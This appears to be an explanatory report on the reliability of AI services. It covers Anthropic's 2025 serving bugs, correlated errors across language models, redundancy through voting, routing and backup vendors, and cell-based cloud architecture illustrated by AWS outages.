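The routing fault had the widest reach. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, two days after the load-balancing change. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one would probably go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

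The compiler flaw was older and came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculated next-token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works natively in FP32. To save time, the compiler could convert some operations to FP32 and leave others in BF16. Two steps that should have produced the same most likely token then used slightly different numbers.

In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.301, which BF16 rounds to about 0.3008. One step, working in FP32, records 0.301 as the highest probability. The next step, working in BF16, keeps only tokens that reach that value, so it discards the most likely token because 0.3008 is too low.

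In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the model should always have chosen it. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to correct a mismatch in precision and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. Before Claude picks a token at random, the software discards very unlikely ones, which requires finding the most probable tokens, an operation called top-k. The model is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over several, and sorting them exactly means moving data between chips. Anthropic used a faster, approximate version that was meant to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and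 dropped the most probable token.

The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other operations to FP32.

Several things delayed the discovery. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which could catch a routing fault that tests on individual servers would miss.

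### Whether more platforms mean better service

The incident supports arguments both for and against running a model on several kinds of chip. If Anthropic had served Claude only on TPUs, the two TPU faults could have reached every user of the affected models. But a company without TPUs would not have had those two bugs, and its engineers would have had to find one routing fault instead of three overlapping problems.

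InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, a competitor whose parent company makes the TPU, questioned whether the flexibility of using several kinds of chip was "truly worth the hit to development speed and customer experience" for Anthropic. Anthropic, however, says it uses three platforms to get enough capacity and to serve users around the world.

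If each platform has two bugs of its own a year, and engineers need ten days to fix each one, a company with one platform gives all its users poor answers for 20 days a year. A company that divides its users equally among three platforms has six bugs a year, but each affects only a third of its users, so the average user still gets poor answers for 20 days. Under these assumptions, adding platforms makes failures smaller but more frequent, and doesn't change how many bad days the average user has.

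Whether running three platforms helps depends largely on how long bugs take to fix. If confusing reports stretch that time from 10 to 15 days, the average user of the three-platform company has 30 bad days. If engineers can compare the platforms and fix the faulty one in five days, the figure falls to 10. With enough spare capacity, they can also move users off a faulty platform before they understand what is wrong with it. Running several platforms seems to have slowed Anthropic down in August 2025, but continuous tests that report results separately for each platform could make it an advantage. These figures also depend on a new platform having no more bugs than the old one, which is an optimistic assumption if the same engineers have to look after all three.

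To settle the question, operators would need to record every quality fault over a year or more. Each entry would show which platforms the fault affected, what share of requests it reached, when it began, when someone noticed it, when it ended, and whether engineers moved users to another platform. Researchers could then compare operators that use several platforms with similar ones that use only one. No such comparison appears to exist. Anthropic's account does not give the share of requests that ran on TPUs, so outsiders cannot calculate how many users the other chips protected.

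The amount of testing is easier to estimate. Suppose a company serves six models, each with two limits on prompt length and four typical batch sizes. That makes 48 configurations to test on one platform and 144 on three. If two versions each of the driver, the compiler and the serving software are in use at any time, each platform has eight possible combinations of software, and the total rises to 1,152.

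Engineers can reduce the work by asking fewer questions or running fewer configurations. Kübler and colleagues removed nearly half of a 12,032-question test by dropping questions whose results never changed in ten deliberately noisy runs, and still kept more than 85% of the changes they were looking for. If every pair of settings has to occur together at least once, about 24 runs may be enough instead of 1,152.

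But with so few runs, the plan would test each combination of model and batch size on only one of the three platforms. The approximate top-k fault occurred only with particular combinations of chip, batch size and model configuration, so the plan would have had about a one in three chance of including any given bad combination. The software engineer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ also quoted, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. A unit test could have compared approximate with exact top-k at every batch size without running the whole model. It might still have missed a fault that depended on the surrounding operations, but it would have been fast enough to run on every platform after every change.

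## Using different models and vendors as backups

A firm can use a second model for failover or cross-checking. Failover sends requests to the second model when the first service is unavailable, so it needs infrastructure that does not fail along with that service. In cross-checking, both models answer the same request and the firm compares the answers, which requires a second model that makes different mistakes from the first.

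A backup that helps during an outage may not help catch wrong answers, and vice versa. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A firm that buys Claude from two of these suppliers may be able to keep working when one has an outage, but it will tend to get the same wrong answers from both. A firm that runs two unrelated models in one data centre can use each to check the other's answers, but a power cut there would stop both.

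An outage can trigger failover automatically, but the only warning of a wrong answer may be that the two models disagree. Take again the two models that each get 200 of 2,000 test questions wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. On 280 questions only one model is wrong, so the answers differ and somebody can investigate. On the other 60, cross-checking helps only if the two wrong answers differ. If they match 60% of the time, 36 wrong answers pass the check, compared with 200 if the firm used one model. However, the firm has to pay for two answers to every question and settle disagreements on 304 questions, about 15% of the total. Numbers are easy to compare, but letters and summaries are much harder.

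### The Knight-Leveson experiment and its repetition

Researchers measured shared mistakes long before language models existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of N-version programming, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran a million more. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

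Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models across five agent systems and asked each for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The main cause was again geometry. Two of the program's 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5.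 A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle.

Using different programming languages did not prevent the shared mistake. There were 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests. Their totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of those 18, and 31% of 419 is about 131. In almost all the other groups,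 the vote never failed, because at least two programs were free of the mistake.

The improvement also depends heavily on one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Nearly any vote would hide most of its mistakes. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures and groups of three about 123.

Voting could not improve on the 27 programs that never failed. These included all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex, so a firm would have done better to choose Codex than to use voting. But it could not have known this from the acceptance tests, because a mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in 200 tests.

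### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors. It covers more than 350 models, tested mainly on multiple-choice questions, and measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both err | Agreement from random guessing |
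|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also agree on more than a third of their errors. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters for cross-checking, because a matching wrong answer passes the check regardless.

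Buying from a different company helps only a little. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors than models from different companies, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture (the basic design of the network) added 8 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the two datasets with that information. Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

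Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. Two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, but for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this increase. When the key is wrong, two models that both find the right answer are counted as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

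*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports the opposite for coding tests. Stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that weaker models shared, such as writing programs too slow for large inputs. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while the coding tests compared how often programs failed the same test with how often they would by chance. A firm therefore cannot assume that stronger models will be better or worse at checking each other, and has to test the pair on its own work.

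Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others. The judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was greater for models from the judge's own company. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong. A firm that uses a second model to estimate how often the first is wrong may therefore get a figure that is too low or too high, and should check some of the first model's answers against known correct ones.

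Error correlations can look high for reasons unrelated to how the models work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average pairwise error correlation was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of systems. But two excellent forecasters would also have correlated errors, since a surprising event makes both wrong in the same direction. The correlation is a good reason to expect little benefit from averaging the three forecasts, but it overstates how similar the models' judgement is.

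### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise figures do not show how often a whole group of models fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen also used a standard statistical model to simulate a group with the same pairwise correlations, and all 67 simulated models failed together on only 2.3% of problems.

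Chen attributes the excess to problems that are hard for every model at once, but the evidence is limited. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The simulation predicts seven or eight such problems, so a few errors in the answer key could explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the method of prediction. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put ordinary correlations between right and wrong answers into a simpler version of the model, which made the actual rate look 32 times the predicted rate instead of about twice.

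All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of such problems. Any smaller group would fail together at least that often, so a firm with two models should not count on a rate that low. The best single model got 16.4% wrong, so its joint failure rate with any one partner is between 5.2% and 16.4%.

How often all the models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. In 130 attempts at multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question. Chen then removed the answer options from some of the questions and had a panel of five models grade the replies. Of the 79 questions that the panel fully graded, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model failed. Lucky guesses explain much of the difference. If 52 models each guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will almost certainly be right. A firm whose users ask open questions should therefore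 not use a multiple-choice test to decide how well its models back each other up.

### Why voting and routing often gain little

A method that picks one of the models' answers will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. On Chen's mathematics problems, this limits accuracy to 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. The gap of 11 percentage points looks worth closing, but that requires knowing which model's answer is correct on each problem.

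One approach is a router, software that reads each request and chooses a model to answer it. Chen tested four routers on easier questions with a pool of 15 models. The best model alone scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The first router achieved 9% of that possible gain, but the uncertainty was large enough that its true effect could have been zero or negative. Two more advanced routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Chen attributes these results to questions rarely containing clues about which model will get them right. Failover avoids this problem because the router only needs to check whether a service is responding.

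With voting, the problem is that weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the same 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 2 points below the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones. When Chen chose six models of similar accuracy, their combined answers scored about 2.7 points higher on average than combined repeated answers from the best model. In the coding tests, no combination of models beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time.

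These results are compatible with the repetition of the Knight-Leveson experiment, because Ron and colleagues compared voting with the average program and Chen compared it with the best. Voting is most useful to a firm that has several models of similar quality and cannot tell which is best. A firm that knows which model is best for its work should usually use that model alone.

Choosing the models carefully helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose them without a graded test. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well each pair's replies compressed together, since replies with similar structure compress better. They also scrambled the characters in each reply and compressed them again to remove the effect of length and the mix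 of characters.

Groups of five models whose members differed most on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose members were equally accurate. They also gave slightly more correct answers (72.4 instead of 71.6). The gain is small, but the measure costs little and needs no answer key. A firm could use it to narrow a long list of models before paying for a proper test.

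### What kind of difference helps

The coding tests compared three ways of making programs differ. The table compares three-way votes among programs from the same source with votes among programs from at least two sources. It shows how much each kind of vote achieved of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

| What varies | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
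| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model had the largest effect, but even using different models achieved less than half of the possible gain. Changing the prompt had almost no effect. The prompts tested were general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to find an unusual solution.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that varying agents' prompts reduced the correlation between their errors almost as much as mixing models. In its simulated prediction market, AI agents running on small models bet on which of two answers to a question about a common misconception was correct. Ten agents based on one model had an error correlation of 0.60. Giving each a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered this to 0.44 without a measurable loss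 of accuracy. Making some agents' answers more random had a similar effect on the correlation but reduced accuracy by about 4 points. Mixing two models lowered the correlation to 0.40.

Assigning a role in the prompt may change which of two answers a model rates as more plausible, but it cannot teach the model a method it has not learned. This could explain why the prompts helped with misconceptions but not with code. For the same reason, a firm should not count one model with two prompts as two independent checks.

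Begin and colleagues also compared versions of AllenAI's Tulu 3 from before and after preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one with the better rating. The error correlation between separate runs of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a version with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. So repeating a question to a finished model gives less new information than repeating it to the earlier version. The experiment compared each model only with itself, so it does not show that preference training at two companies makes their models more alike.

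Different models can still fail together if they all read the same faulty information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated groups of three AI reviewers that approve or reject changes to computer systems, with two votes enough for approval. In one example, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring tool reports that nobody is using the copy, although three queries are still running.

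| Simulated reviewers | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same faulty source | 97.3% |
| Different models, same faulty source | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate sources | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate sources | 6.7% |

The simulation used no real language models. It assumed that each reviewer would usually accept the faulty source, whichever model it ran on, and the results follow from that assumption. If each reviewer accepts the source 90% of the time, at least two out of three will do so 97% of the time. Real models might differ more, since one might flag an implausible reading. He and Yu have published 120 test cases to test this. Until somebody runs them, the simulation is best read as a reason to trace where each reviewer gets its information, as a firm traces which data centres its services share.

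A test with real vision models suggests that using different models can sometimes help more than using separate evidence. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) used images from a driving simulator to test software that finds objects such as cars and people. One detector using one camera handled 80.6% of objects correctly. With four more cameras, at least one view gave the right result for 90.3%. With the original camera and four additional, different detectors, at least one detector was right for 95.6%. But all five cameras were within 1.2 metres of one another, so they often had the same blind spots. A radar might have added more than another camera.

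A model may share fewer mistakes with a person than with another model. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs from 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to an online contest before such models were common. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test. For one task, they selected programs that on average failed once in 100,000 tests. Pairing a human's program with a model's cut the failure rate by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two humans and 119 for two models. On another task, some human-model pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. The exact factors are uncertain because so few failures remain at these rates, and the study covers only three small problems. Even so, a firm that still has an older program or a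 trained person for a job should consider keeping one as a check on its AI system.

### Models that are not standard transformers

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design built around attention. One alternative is a state-space model such as Mamba, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. It might lose a detail on page 3 of a long contract that a transformer could look up, so the two might make different mistakes. Whether they do in practice is still largely unknown.

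Kim and colleagues' finding about architecture does not show whether a non-transformer would check a transformer better than another transformer would. They recorded only whether two models had the same base architecture, and two transformers of different designs counted as different. Almeida and colleagues included a non-transformer, the Mamba model falcon-mamba-7b, but almost all its programs were completely wrong. A model that nearly always fails will almost always fail when its partner does, so the result shows only that this one was too weak to use. To show an advantage, a test would need a non-transformer about as accurate as the transformer it is meant to check.

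Nagao and Machida provide more direct evidence, though from a different field, object detection. They paired the detector YOLOv8n with several others, including RT-DETR, and measured how often at least one detector in each pair was right. YOLOv8n is a convolutional network, which examines an image through small filters, while RT-DETR is a transformer.

| Partner for YOLOv8n | Type | At least one right |
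|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | Convolutional, same family | 84.5% |
| YOLOv11n | Convolutional, same family | 85.5% |
| RT-DETR | Transformer | 90.4% |
| FCOS | Convolutional, different family | 92.2% |

Pairing a YOLO model with a detector from outside the YOLO family helped, but RT-DETR, a transformer, was a less effective partner than FCOS, a convolutional model. This may be because FCOS was also more accurate on its own. The benefit seems to depend on how differently the two designs approach the task, which the labels "transformer" and "convolutional" indicate only roughly.

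Models with different architectures may still make the same errors if they share training data. If a false claim appears on thousands of websites, any model trained on those sites may repeat it. Spiro found that the three language models' forecasts had much the same biases by subject as people's forecasts from before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five subjects. Tieman and Markou suspect that their 38 models differed so little because of similar data and architectures, and perhaps distillation (training one model on another's answers). Neither study tested these explanations.

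A suitable experiment would train four models, one for each pairing of two architectures with two separate collections of text, and bring all four to similar accuracy. If models trained on the same text shared most of their errors despite their different architectures, a firm would gain little from seeking unusual designs. Until such an experiment is done, it makes sense to choose a non-transformer as a check only if it does well on the firm's own questions and measurably fails on different ones from the model it checks.

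### What a second vendor costs

A firm that uses its second vendor only during outages may pay little in fees, but preparing for the switch takes work. Engineers usually refine a model's standing instructions by trial and error, and wording that suits one model may work less well on another. Models from different vendors also differ in how they call outside tools, how much text they accept and which requests they refuse. The firm therefore needs a second version of its instructions and has to make most later changes twice.

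The firm should rerun its tests after every change. Suppose it revises its instructions 12 times a year and each vendor replaces its model four times. The firm would run its tests 16 times a year with one vendor and 32 times with two, 24 for its own revisions and eight for the new models. If it uses the models to check each other, it should also recalculate their joint failure rate after each change. When only one model has changed, it can reuse the other's stored answers.

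The backup will often be worse at the job, especially if the firm chose its main model because it was the best. This matters little for failover. If the main model is right 90% of the time but unavailable for 1% of requests, the firm answers 89.1% of all requests correctly. A backup that is right 80% of the time raises this to 89.9%, and one as good as the main model would raise it only to 90%. A weak model does far more damage when models vote on answers, because it can affect every answer.

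During the outage, the share of wrong answers doubles from 10% to 20%, which the average doesn't show. If one wrong answer does as much harm as six right ones do good, the main model is worth using because it gives nine right answers for every wrong one. The backup gives only four, so using it would do more harm than good, and the firm should let those requests wait. A firm might therefore switch its writing assistant to the backup but pause a tool that checks medical doses.

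Switching in the middle of a task is harder than switching between tasks. The second model can read the conversation so far, but it may not have access to the first model's hidden reasoning. If the first service fails while an agent is sending invoices, the backup might send some of them again. To prevent this, the firm has to record each completed action outside both models, so that the backup can check what remains to be done.

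Vendors commonly limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and a limit that is ample for occasional tests may be far too low for the firm's full load. The firm therefore also needs to agree on a higher limit with its backup vendor in advance. Even that may not be enough if many other firms switch to the same vendor at the same time.

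## Dividing a service into cells and regions

An operator can limit failures without a second vendor by dividing its service into cells that all run the same software on the same kind of chip. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has built services this way for more than a decade and describes the practice in *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024). AI companies appear to have published little about how they divide their own services, so AWS's practice is the best available guide.

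### Building a cell

In an AI service, a self-contained cell needs a login check, stored conversations, a scheduler and enough accelerators for at least one copy of each model. A router in front of the cells reads an identifier in each request, such as a customer number, and sends the request to that customer's cell.

The simplest rule for assigning customers to cells is to divide the customer number by the number of cells and use the remainder. With ten cells, customer 4,127 goes to cell 7. But if the operator adds an eleventh cell, the remainder changes for ten of every 11 customers, and all their data has to move. AWS describes a two-step method in which the router sorts customers into tens of thousands of small groups, then looks up each group's cell in a table. To fill an eleventh cell, the operator moves only about one group in 11. AWS also recommends a list of exceptions, which lets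 the operator isolate a harmful customer or give a very large one its own cell.

Every cell depends on the router, so a fault there can stop the whole service. AWS therefore limits the router to finding the right cell and passing on the request. If the router keeps its routing table in its own memory, it can keep working when the control plane fails. Software that reads each prompt to choose a model is much more complicated and would be safer inside the cells.

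Calls between cells undo much of the benefit of dividing a service into cells. Suppose each request uses five internal services, and one of ten cells has a fault that automatic health checks miss. If each call goes to a random cell, 59% of requests avoid the faulty one (0.9 to the power of 5), compared with 90% if all five calls stay in the cell where the request arrived. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* makes the same calculation for two services spread over three sites, where keeping calls within a site raises the share from four-ninths to two-thirds.

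Cells concentrate failures on fewer people, which is not always better. AWS suggests asking whether it is worse for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail or for 5% of customers to have every request fail. The answer depends partly on retries. If an AI agent needs 50 steps to finish a task and cannot retry a failed step, a 5% failure rate for everyone means only 8% of tasks succeed. Concentrating the failures in one small cell would let 95% of customers finish. But if failures are random and the agent can retry each step twice, more than 99% of tasks succeed even when the failures affect everyone.

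Like adding platforms, dividing a service makes failures smaller but more frequent, so total downtime does not automatically fall. AWS expects each cell to fail less often and recover faster because engineers can test a small cell at full load and have fewer machines to check when something fails. This is plausible, but AWS gives no figures to support it.

### How much spare capacity cells need

If one of n equal cells fails, the other n − 1 must carry the full load. Each cell therefore needs 1/(n − 1) of the capacity the whole service normally uses, and all n together need n/(n − 1) times that capacity. To survive the loss of two cells, they need n/(n − 2) times that capacity.

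| Cells | Total capacity to survive losing one | Total capacity to survive losing two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200% | Not possible |
| 3 | 150% | 300% |
| 5 | 125% | 167% |
| 10 | 111% | 125% |
| 20 | 105% | 111% |

These figures assume that the surviving cells share the extra load equally. If the router sends all of a failed cell's users to one neighbour, that neighbour needs double its normal capacity, however many cells there are.

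AWS aims for static stability, meaning that a system keeps working without changes when something it depends on fails. It therefore keeps spare machines running all the time, so a service spread over three sites has 50% more capacity than it normally needs. Starting new machines only after a failure is cheaper, but as AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* points out, this requires a working control plane and enough free machines elsewhere. When accelerators are scarce, an operator cannot count on finding hundreds of them just after a region has failed, especially if other customers are looking too.

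Dividing a service into small cells takes more chips than the formula suggests when the model is large, because each cell must hold whole copies of the model. Suppose one copy needs 64 chips and the service needs 20 copies at its busiest, or 1,280 chips. The table shows what the service needs to survive the loss of one cell if all cells are the same size.

| Cells | Copies in each cell | Total copies | Total chips | Extra chips |
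|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 2,560 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1,600 | 25% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 1,920 | 50% |
| 11 | 2 | 22 | 1,408 | 10% |
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 1,344 | 5% |

Ten cells need more chips than 11. If one of the ten fails, the remaining nine would have only 18 copies at two each, so identical cells would each need a third copy. The operator could reduce the waste by giving only three cells a third copy, for a total of 23 copies.

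One broken chip can stop a whole cell in the layout with 21 single-copy cells, although that layout looks cheapest. If each chip is out of service 0.1% of the time and there are no spares, a copy that needs 64 working chips is unavailable about 6% of the time. On average, 1.3 of the 21 cells would be down, which is more than the plan allows for. An operator with very large models will therefore probably want a few big cells, each with spare chips, even though a fault in one cell affects more users.

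Rarely used models raise the cost further. An old model may need only one copy to serve all its users, but putting it in each of ten cells takes ten. The operator could keep it in only two cells, but a fault in one would then affect half the model's users until they move to the other. The operator could also use spare chips for work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight, provided it can stop that work quickly when a cell fails.

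### Shuffle sharding

One customer can disable a whole cell by sending a flood of requests or a single request that crashes the servers. Shuffle sharding reduces the harm to other customers by giving each customer a different combination of servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight workers (servers or groups of servers) in which each customer uses two, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs.

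If a harmful customer disables its two workers, only customers with the same pair lose both of theirs. That is one pair in 28, or about 4% of customers if the pairs are equally common. Another 12 pairs (43%) lose one worker, and 15 (54%) lose neither. If the operator had divided the eight workers into four fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers would have lost both.

Customers who lose one worker can continue only if their software retries failed requests on the other. The six remaining workers also need spare capacity, because each one's load rises by about 29% if the unharmed customers send as many requests as before.

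The protection improves quickly with more workers. AWS's Route 53, which helps computers find the network addresses of websites, has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each website four of them, allowing about 730 billion combinations. AWS also ensures that no two websites share more than two servers. Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding* describes a smaller system that gives each customer four of 50 partitions. Two random customers have a 71% chance of sharing no partitions, but some partitions may get much more work than others.

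Shuffle sharding protects less well when several customers cause failures at once. If each customer is assigned two of eight workers, two harmful customers with no workers in common disable 21% of all possible pairs, three disable 54%, and four disable the whole service. This could happen if a popular program sent the same crashing prompt from many customers' accounts. Shuffle sharding also takes many chips for large models because every worker needs a full copy, so eight workers for the 64-chip model would need 512 chips. AWS recommends using it only inside a cell, since workers that served several cells would connect them.

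### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones within 100 kilometres of each other, and each zone is a group of data centres with separate power. According to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), the company considered joining its regions into one seamless network when it planned its second region, in Ireland. It kept them separate, but the outage of October 2025 showed that the separation was incomplete.

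The outage began in us-east-1, the region in Northern Virginia, with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these lists into effect from three different zones. The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when events happen in an unlucky order:

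1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer lists, and a faster Enactor applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list for DynamoDB's main address in the region with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor deleted lists that were much older than its own, including the one that had just come into use.

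DynamoDB's main address in the region now no longer pointed to any servers, and the deletion stopped the Enactors from applying further lists. Engineers had to repair the records by hand. AWS had placed the Enactors in different zones so that one failure would not stop updates. But they could all change the same record, so two Enactors, each performing its normal task, disabled the database for the whole region.

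The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Machines that customers were already renting kept working, but new ones did not start normally again until 1:50 pm. The launch system relied on DynamoDB to maintain a lease, a temporary record of control, on each physical server. When the database returned, so many leases needed renewal that they expired before the system could finish, and each failure added more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Customers with spare machines already running were much better off than those who planned to start them during a failure.

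Automatic failover then made the problem worse. New machines entered service before their network settings arrived, so health checks failed even where the underlying equipment was working. The load balancers, which spread requests among machines, then removed healthy capacity. Connection errors stopped after engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 am. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover.

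Much of the failure stayed in Virginia. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they no longer matched the ones in Virginia. But some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website in other regions. In every region, some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries because Redshift looked up their permissions in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. The site could bypass its account system if that system did not respond, but the system returned invalid data instead.

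These problems outside Virginia lasted less than three hours, but the outage affected many more people through companies that relied on the region. heise's *AWS Outage* reported that the outage disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours.

Some of the dependence on Virginia is deliberate. AWS's *Global services* lists Virginia as the location of the only control plane for IAM, which manages identities and permissions in AWS's standard commercial regions. If that control plane fails, AWS can still check existing permissions, but customers may be unable to change them. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* says that creating a storage area in any region also depends on Virginia. A firm that plans to recover in Oregon should therefore set up its storage and permissions there in advance.

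### The loss of two zones in the UAE

On 1 March 2026, drone strikes during the war in the Middle East began to disable AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates. In notices from the following days, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities there and that a strike near a facility in Bahrain had damaged it. AWS's storage service, S3, kept working normally after one of the UAE region's three zones lost power, because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of one. After a second zone failed, customers had trouble storing and retrieving data. Existing machines in the third zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones.

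TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* observes that the strikes defeated the usual plan of using zones as backups for one another. To survive on one zone out of three, a service would have needed three times its normal capacity. Keeping a copy in another region may cost less, and AWS advised customers to move to another region. But responses from a distant region take longer to arrive, and some customers have to keep their data in a particular country.

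Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported that the strikes seemed to cause only local disruption, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had spread around the world. The location may explain this as much as the kind of damage does. Other regions depend on control planes in Virginia, so physical damage there could cause much wider disruption than it did in the UAE.

The available evidence does not support the claim by Improve the News Foundation (2026) that the damaged data centres caused Claude's outage on 2 March. Anthropic's incident log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), describes problems with logging in and out, and later with some API functions, but does not mention AWS or the Middle East. Feng, in *Claude's Global Outage*, suggests that a sudden rise in users caused the outage and quotes Anthropic as saying it had faced "unprecedented demand". That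 explanation is more plausible, but the incident log does not confirm it.

### What cells cannot contain

Dividing a service into cells does not contain a fault in something all the cells use, such as a login system or a control plane. The operator can give each cell its own copy of these systems, but every copy may have the same error in its code. After the October outage, AWS turned off the software that manages DynamoDB's addresses worldwide, because the same race condition could have occurred in other regions.

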